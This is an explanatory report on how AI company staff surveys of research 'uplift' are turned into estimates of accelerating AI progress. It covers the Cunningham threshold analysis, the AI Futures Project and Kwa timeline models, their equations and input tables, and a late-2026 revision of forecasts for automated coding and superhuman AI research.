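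This condition is about how fast uplift rises with capability, whereas an automated share describes how much work AI does at one moment. If labour were the only research input and AI's tasks needed no human time, a 15% gain per point would require the share of work left to people to shrink by 13% each time, for example from 50% to 43.5% or from 10% to 8.7%. A company that has automated 90% of its research tasks could therefore still fail the condition if the next model automates hardly any of the rest.

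### How reported uplift enters the estimate

Nobody has measured how much research effort rises with each index point, so Cunningham and colleagues estimate it from staff surveys. They start with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 alongside Claude Code. Evidence from that time did not clearly show any speedup, so they set uplift at 1x. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and they pair it with the 4x from the Mythos Preview survey:

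ln 4/16 = 0.087

Their estimate of about 9% per point comes from this, and it is below the 15% threshold. They expect 4x is too high, which would make the true figure even lower.

The result changes roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the reported uplift. Using the 1.4x to 2x uplift that METR's survey found in the value of people's work, instead of 4x, gives 2% to 4% per point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would require an uplift of 11.7x.

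The calculation also combines figures for two different models. Staff rated Mythos Preview, but the 16 points are for Claude Opus 4.8. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.8, it does not advance beyond the company's most capable model. If Mythos Preview scores 20 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet rather than 16, the estimate falls to 7%.

A larger problem is that research effort in the model includes computing power for experiments, not just researchers' productivity. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that research effort tends to rise less than human productivity. Under Greenblatt's rule, a serial uplift of 4x raises research effort only 2.1x, which lowers the estimate from 9% to 5% per point.

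Some of the uplift may also come from using more AI rather than better AI. Cunningham and colleagues note that at OpenAI, the share of research computing power devoted to running AI for internal coding grew 100-fold in six months. If a company runs ten times as many agents on the same model, its researchers may get more done even though the index score hasn't changed. The calculation would count all of that gain as an effect of capability.

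These problems mostly make the 9% figure too high, but it is also an average over the whole period, and the effect of recent models may be larger. Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. In Anthropic's informal polls, self-rated uplift doubled between Claude Mythos 5 and a later internal model. If those ratings accurately measured research effort, the gain would cross the threshold of 15% per point, provided the two models were less than 4.5 points apart. The polls are too weak to support that conclusion, but the two-year average can't rule it out.

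### How firm the threshold is

The 15% is no more certain than the 9%. It is based on the assumption that algorithmic efficiency triples each year, but Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates as high as tenfold. Only that assumption changes in the table.

| Yearly growth in algorithmic efficiency | Research effort needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.5x | 18% |
| 3x | 15% |
| 3.5x | 13% |
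| 10x | 7% |

At tenfold growth, the same 9% would be above the threshold. But if research inputs have grown fivefold a year instead of threefold, because companies now spend much more on running AI for research, the threshold rises to 23%. The tripling of algorithmic efficiency is a 2024 estimate that predates coding agents, so combining it with current spending could be misleading.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a way to estimate the gain per point without asking staff. If companies divide their spending efficiently, the gain equals the share of research spending that goes on running AI, multiplied by the percentage increase in AI copies that would be worth as much as one index point. Earlier work suggests that this increase is roughly 15% to 30%. Even at 30%, running AI would have to take about half of research spending for the gain to reach the 15% threshold. Companies haven't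 published that share. If it were 10%, the gain would be only 1.5% to 3% per point.

In a note for METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They say they can't rule out an extended and rapid acceleration.

Acceleration could also start and then run out. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI helps researchers improve only one of them. If that process becomes ten times as efficient, total efficiency rises by

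1/(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 1.8x

The gain can never exceed 2x, however good AI becomes at improving the process. This is Amdahl's law applied to computing power instead of working hours. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, and expect AI to help most where results are easy to check, such as making existing models run faster.

They recommend a randomised trial to measure the productivity gain from extra capability. An AI company could give some research teams its newest model and others the previous one, with the same budget for running it. The difference in completed research per index point would replace the survey answers in the calculation. To estimate total research effort rather than labour alone, the company would also have to hold each team's computing power for experiments fixed.

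## How timeline models turn uplift into dates

Timeline models forecast when AI will reach a milestone, such as doing all the coding at an AI company. Some now start by converting today's uplift into a share of work automated. They then make an assumption about how that share will rise as AI improves, and project how fast AI will improve. An error in the conversion therefore shifts every date the model forecasts.

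The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, has published the most detailed model of this kind. The group's members include Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland. The first milestone in their model is the *Automated Coder*, an AI so valuable that a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. METR's Thomas Kwa built a simpler version of the model.

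### The AI Futures Model's coding module

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) measures capability as effective compute (training compute times algorithmic efficiency). Its coding module converts effective compute into an amount of coding labour.

The model starts with the share of coding tasks that AI can automate, which follows a logistic (S-shaped) curve in the logarithm of effective compute. Once AI can do a task, it keeps getting more efficient at it. The company divides its engineers and computing power among the tasks to get the most done, and the model adds together human and AI labour on each task.

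A CES function combines the tasks into total coding labour. According to METR, the default value of ρ is −2, which makes σ one third, so extra work on one task makes up only slightly for too little on another. Dividing the total by what the engineers would produce without AI gives the coding uplift. If AI labour on the automated tasks is practically unlimited, the formula is

U = (1/(1 − f))^1.5

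If 100 engineers are spread evenly over 100 kinds of task and AI takes over 37 of them, the engineers can put 1.59 times as much work into each of the other 63. Under Amdahl's law the uplift would be 1.59x, but in this model it is 2x, because abundant work on the 37 automated tasks adds a little value. A measured uplift of 2x therefore implies an automated share of 37% in this model and 50% under Amdahl's law. For an uplift of 4x, the shares are 60% and 75%. In the full model AI labour is limited, so the share behind a given uplift is somewhat higher than this formula gives.

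Three numbers determine an S-shaped curve: its height, steepness and midpoint. The forecasters use three inputs to set them. The first is their estimate of today's uplift, which fixes one point on the curve. The second is an assumption about the curve's shape, for example whether a few hard tasks remain unautomated long after AI can do the rest. The third is the level of effective compute at which AI can do every coding task. In the 2025 version, the forecasters set this level by extrapolating METR's time horizons. A time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that AI completes at a given success rate.

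The curve levels off at 105% by default. Although a share above 100% has no meaning, this ceiling lets the curve reach 100% at a definite level of capability. With a ceiling of exactly 100%, it would approach full automation without reaching it. Kwa calls the 105% somewhat arbitrary.

The rest of the model takes the square root of coding labour to convert it from parallel to serial uplift. It combines this with computing power for experiments and adds *research taste*, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. The resulting research improves algorithms, which raises effective compute again.

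### Kwa's eight-parameter model

Kwa's model has eight parameters where the AI Futures Model has 33. It treats coding and research taste as one kind of work. In the text as revised on 11 February, METR (2026) describes two assumptions as deliberately conservative: AI never automates 100% of the work, and tasks can't substitute for each other at all. The model has two equations:

S′ = (L/(1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1−β)

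f/(1 − f) = (CS/H)^v

S is the efficiency of algorithms and S′ is its rate of improvement. L is human labour, C is computing power and f is the automated share, so L/(1 − f) is the labour on each task that AI can't do. The exponents α and ζ set the returns to labour and computing power, and the higher β is, the faster improvements get harder to find. In the second equation, which is a rearranged logistic curve, CS is effective compute and H is the level at which AI can automate half the tasks. The exponent v sets how quickly better AI leads to more automation.

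| Input | Assumed value or range |
|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency, January 2026 | 5x a year |
| Automated share, January 2026 (f) | 25% to 50% |
| Slowness of automation (1/v) | 1.5 to 4.2 |
| Difficulty of further improvement (β) | 0.3 to 1 |
| Returns to labour and computing power together (α + ζ) | 0.8 to 1 |
| Labour's part of those returns | 12% to 35% |
| Human labour (L) | doubles yearly until 2029, then grows 10% a year |
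| Computing power (C) | 2.6x a year until 2029, then slows from 2x to 1.25x a year by 2058 |

Kwa based the ranges for the model's inputs on other models and on asking around. The model runs many simulations with values sampled from these ranges, and the median simulation reaches 99% automation in 2032. In most simulations, algorithms also become 1,000 to 10 million times as efficient by 2035.

Readers can roughly check the result by hand. Effective compute now grows 2.6 × 5, or 13-fold, a year. At the middle of the range for 1/v, the ratio f/(1 − f) doubles about every nine months. Going from a share of 37.5% to 99% raises that ratio from 0.6 to 99, which takes 7.4 doublings, or about five and a half years, and would end in the second half of 2031. The full model gives a somewhat later date, partly because growth in computing power slows after 2029.

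The date depends most on β and on 1/v, the slowness of automation. If β is 0.9, the median moves to 2034. It moves to 2036 only if 1/v exceeds 3.6, the value at which effective compute must grow 37-fold to raise the automated share from 50% to 73%. Labour's part of the returns, α, hardly affects the date, partly because it is at most 0.35. At that limit, the hundredfold uplift that comes with 99% automation speeds up research only fivefold. Growth in computing power accounts for much of the remaining speedup.

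Kwa thinks any reasonable model would predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036 unless progress stalls or someone deliberately slows it. Lifland finds the model implausibly confident that 99% automation will come before 2040. Kwa agrees that he is less certain overall than the model's output suggests, since the output reflects only uncertainty about the parameters, and every simulation assumes the same S-shaped curve. A reader who added bottlenecks to the model found that they delayed the result by perhaps two years, and that the shape of the curve mattered more.

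A newer uplift estimate would bring the date forward. In July, Kwa put the uplift of Anthropic's researchers at about 2.5x. Under Amdahl's law, that means 60% of their work is automated, which is near the top of his January range projected forward to July. If the 2.5x is serial uplift, it has to be squared first, and the share becomes 84%. Both shares are probably too high, because the 2.5x includes the value of code that researchers wouldn't have written before.

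### Why forecasters extrapolate U − 1

Under Amdahl's law, with tasks that need no human time, U is 1/(1 − f). Subtracting 1 gives

U − 1 = f/(1 − f)

The right-hand side is the odds of automation, the automated share divided by the share still left to people. At 50% the odds are 1 and at 80% they are 4. If f follows a logistic curve over time, its odds grow exponentially:

f = 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − t₀))) means that f/(1 − f) = e^(k(t − t₀))

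So assuming that U − 1 doubles at regular intervals is the same as assuming that the automated share follows an S-shaped curve with a ceiling of 100%. Kwa's second equation makes U − 1 a power of effective compute, so U − 1 grows this way in his model as long as effective compute grows steadily.

Extrapolating U itself backwards would make no sense. If U is 2x today and doubles every five months, it would have been 1x five months ago and 0.5x five months before that. U − 1 instead shrinks towards zero as we go back to the time before AI was useful.

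The identity is exact only at σ = 0. Doubling U − 1 from 1 to 2 raises the automated share from 50% to 67% at σ = 0, but from 37% to 52% at σ = 1/3.

### The three-parameter model

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, turned this into a forecast with three inputs: today's coding uplift, the time in which U − 1 doubles, and the uplift at which an Automated Coder exists. Kokotajlo's median estimates are 2x, five months and 20x. The number of months until the milestone is

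doubling time × log₂((20 − 1)/(U − 1))

With U at 2x, U − 1 has to grow from 1 to 19. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028.

| Date | Uplift (U) | Automated share under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|
| August 2026 | 2x | 50% |
| January 2027 | 3x | 67% |
| June 2027 | 5x | 80% |
| November 2027 | 9x | 89% |
| April 2028 | 17x | 94% |
| May 2028 | 20x | 95% |

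The next table shows the results of the same calculation, in months, for other inputs. A nine-month doubling time is about the middle of Kwa's range, and the fast end of that range is close to Kokotajlo's five months.

| Uplift today | Doubling every 3.5 months | Every 5 months | Every 9 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2x | 23 | 33 | 59 |
| 2x | 15 | 21 | 38 |
| 4x | 9 | 13 | 24 |

An error in the estimate of today's uplift shifts the date most when the uplift is small. Going from 1.04x to 1.2x makes U − 1 about five times as large, which moves the date by nearly a year at a five-month doubling time. Going from 6x to 12x moves it by less than six months.

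The 20x threshold is hard to test. The full AI Futures Model gives 32x in the median case, and the AI Futures Project lowered this because the model ignores that AI can be less efficient than people at coding tasks. A commenter on the forecast objected that speeding up human coders, by any amount, doesn't show that AI could work without them. Suppose AI does 95% of the coding instantly and can't do the other 5%. Engineers can then spend all their time on that 5%, so the uplift is 20x, but a company without engineers would produce nothing.

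Now suppose AI can also do the last 5%, which takes engineers 24 minutes of an eight-hour day, but needs a whole day to do it. AI alone then finishes as much in a day as the engineers would without AI, which just meets the definition of an Automated Coder. Together, AI and the engineers produce 21 times as much as the engineers alone. Uplift is 5% higher than in the first case, but only the second case reaches the milestone.

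In other cases the threshold could be far below 20x. If AI alone and engineers alone produced equal amounts, and their combined output was the sum of the two, the uplift at the milestone would be 2x. The commenter is therefore right that uplift can't establish the milestone without evidence about what AI can do unaided. Uplift can still show how quickly the remaining human work is shrinking.

If the curve's ceiling is above 100%, U − 1 grows almost exponentially at first, then faster as AI automates the last tasks. The table starts from a 50% share and a doubling time of five months, and uses Amdahl's law instead of the model's CES function.

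| Ceiling of the curve | Months until AI can do every task |
|---|---|
| 100% | never |
| 101% | 34 |
| 105% | 23 |
| 110% | 20 |

Forecasters have to guess the ceiling because nobody can observe it while AI still does only half the work. Choosing 101% instead of 105% moves the forecast date almost a year later.

### Where the inputs come from

Kokotajlo's 2x is a compromise between conflicting sources. He treats 1.04x, the result for newly recruited developers in METR's second trial, as roughly a lower bound because developers held some tasks back from the trial. He also considers the 4x from Anthropic's April survey and Ryan Greenblatt's private estimate of a 1.7x uplift to research labour as a whole, where the uplift to coding is presumably higher.

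The doubling time depends mostly on what Anthropic's staff report about themselves.

| Model in use | Who answered, and how | Reported uplift | U − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | Median of staff chosen from the 30 heaviest users of Claude Code | 1.25x | 0.25 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | Geometric mean of a survey of technical staff | 4x | 3 |
| Claude Mythos 5, mid-2026 | Informal polls and interviews | about 6x | 5 |
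| Unreleased model, autumn 2026 | Informal polls and interviews | about 12x | 11 |

Between the first two surveys, U − 1 rose 12-fold in seven months, doubling every two months. The AI Futures Project lengthens the doubling time to about 3.5 months because Mythos Preview was ahead of the long-term trend in capability. The trend would have reached that level roughly a year after Sonnet 4.5, so the project spreads the growth over a year instead of seven months. Kokotajlo uses a longer doubling time of five months because he partly defers to Lifland and Greenblatt, who have the impression that growth has been slower.

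The comparison is uncertain because the samples differ. Heavy users of Claude Code probably gained more than their colleagues in 2025, so the uplift for all staff may have started below 1.25x and grown even faster. But the later respondents may have counted tasks they would never have done without AI, which would make the 4x too high. If the true figure in April was 2x, U − 1 rose only fourfold, and its doubling time is 3.5 months without the trend correction and 6.3 months with it.

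The AI Futures Project expects staff to overestimate their uplift, but argues that the trend is still accurate unless the bias has grown. That is true if staff exaggerate the gain, U − 1, by the same factor each time, but not if they exaggerate it by a fixed amount. If every answer was 0.2 too high, the gain really rose from 0.05 to 2.8, or 56-fold, and its doubling time is more than a third shorter than the answers imply. It would be more serious if people exaggerated more when a new model impressed them, because growth would then look too fast.

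The autumn figure, which The Indian Express reports from METR's assessment of Anthropic, roughly fits the trend. U − 1 rose from 3 to 11 in about six months, doubling every three to four months. But this adds little support for the trend, because the informal polls are weak evidence and could share any bias in the earlier surveys.

### Uplift or time horizons

Kwa built his model partly because he distrusted the AI Futures Model's use of time horizons. That model's date for an Automated Coder depends heavily on whether each doubling of the time horizon takes less effective compute than the one before. Changing this parameter could move the date from 2028 to 2049. Kwa argues that time horizons are too poorly defined to determine the parameter, and that even rough estimates of uplift would allow much narrower forecasts.

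Lifland was sceptical, replying that forecasters have very little evidence about current uplift or its trend, including whether the automated share rises along a logistic curve. After talking, the two agreed that uplift could plausibly be the better basis by the end of 2026, though they may still have disagreed about how likely that was.

Kwa's best argument is that uplift was already evidence against the latest dates. If uplift was 1.6x at the start of 2026 and at most 1.25x a year earlier, the automated share rose from at most 20% to 37.5%, and the ratio of automated to remaining work rose at least 2.4-fold. If that ratio keeps growing at the same rate, AI will do 95% of the work when its time horizon is about 14 years. Lifland's median estimate of the time horizon required for an Automated Coder was 125 years. Kwa concluded that dates much after 2045 were unlikely.

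The premise about early 2025 is fairly well supported, since METR's first trial found that AI slowed developers down at that time. The 1.6x figure is less well supported, because it was the AI Futures Project's own estimate rather than a measurement, and Lifland later corrected it to 1.8x. If the true uplift was 1.3x, the odds may have risen only 1.2-fold. Kwa acknowledges that both his range for uplift and the 125 years are educated guesses.

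The AI Futures Project has since moved towards using uplift as an input, as Kwa does. Kokotajlo wrote in December 2025 that coding uplift would be a much better trend to extrapolate if the data existed. He moved his median for an Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In August, the group added uplift and AI companies' revenue as alternatives to time horizons, and gave uplift the most weight. Its forecasters now specify the current uplift and how quickly it doubles, and the model calculates when AI will be able to do every coding task.

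All three methods gave similar dates, which the group found encouraging. But the methods are less independent than they look, because the same people chose the inputs for each by judgement. The group tried not to look at the results before choosing the inputs, but acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased. Lifland also saw the output of the simple uplift model before setting his own uplift inputs.

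The forecasts are still wide even though they use uplift. The table gives each forecaster's overall view in August, assuming progress is as fast as technically feasible.

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

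Lifland's range supports his side of the argument. He accepts uplift as an input, but his early and late dates are still 43 years apart, mostly because the model could be wrong in ways that its parameters don't represent.

Time horizons have the advantage that METR can measure them on fixed tasks, but they vary greatly with the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that horizons are around 20 times as long on software tasks that are easy and cheap to check as on METR's tasks. On randomly chosen work inside AI companies, they are a half to a third as long as on METR's. A factor of 20 is more than four doublings, so the choice of tasks can shift a forecast by as much as the whole climb from 2x to 20x in the three-parameter model. Measuring uplift across all of a person's work avoids this problem. Surveys attempt this, but most trials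 don't.

### Setting the share from computing power

Epoch AI's model of AI and economic growth, *GATE* (2025), uses neither measure. One module calculates effective compute from investment in AI, and a second converts effective compute into automation. As effective compute grows, AI can do more kinds of task, and companies can run more "digital workers" on the tasks it already does. A third calculates how much this adds to economic output, some of which people reinvest in AI.

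According to the AI Futures Project, GATE bases the training compute needed for full automation on comparisons with the human brain. It then assumes a gap in effective compute between 20% and 100% automation. With the median inputs, GATE predicts general AI in 2034.

A model like this produces an uplift estimate that forecasters can check. Suppose AI automates 20% of tasks at some level of effective compute and 100% at 10,000 times that level, and the share rises evenly with each tenfold increase. At 100 times the starting level, the share is 60%, which gives an uplift of 2.5x under Amdahl's law. If reliable trials at that point found 1.3x, the model's compute requirement for full automation would probably be too low, or the share doesn't rise evenly. This approach doesn't depend on staff self-reports, but nobody has shown that the brain is a good guide to how much computing power automation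 takes.

### The November revision

Three months after its August forecast, the AI Futures Project moved its dates sharply earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) take this to mean that AI alone makes progress 1.7 times as fast. Even with Kokotajlo's inputs, the most aggressive of the three sets, their model's probability of reaching that speedup by November had been less than 4%.

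Under Greenblatt's rule, speeding up overall progress by 1.7x takes a serial uplift of about 3.7x or a parallel uplift of about 14x. The result was so surprising because the three-parameter model, starting from 2x in August with a five-month doubling time, would have predicted only about 2.5x by November. Restarting the model from 3.7x gives an Automated Coder around January 2028, and restarting it from 14x gives early 2027, so the forecast now depends on whether the model should use serial or parallel uplift.

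All the forecasters now expect a *Superhuman AI Researcher* in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. At this milestone, which comes after the Automated Coder, a company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Extrapolating staff-reported uplift gives mid-2028, the latest date among the methods the forecasters list. When they keep only the AI Futures Model simulations that match the 1.7x figure, the median is February 2027. The median moves later if the simulations must also match a 1.2x acceleration in May, because growth between the two dates is then slower.

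They published quickly and warn that the modelling may contain errors. METR's assessment influenced the new dates most, and METR acknowledges that much of the redacted evidence behind it had several plausible interpretations. The evidence for the acceleration is stronger than the evidence for its cause. Scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and METR is confident that faster growth in training compute isn't the reason.

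Data from other companies are less dramatic. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* examines figures from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. Between June and October, the length of real research tasks that AI completes 80% of the time at OpenAI grew much more slowly than *AI 2027* or an extrapolation of METR's horizons would predict. Naam uses little if any data from Anthropic, which hasn't released comparable detail, so progress could have accelerated there but not at OpenAI. Uplift could also have risen at OpenAI without AI completing longer tasks, if researchers there hand over many more short ones.
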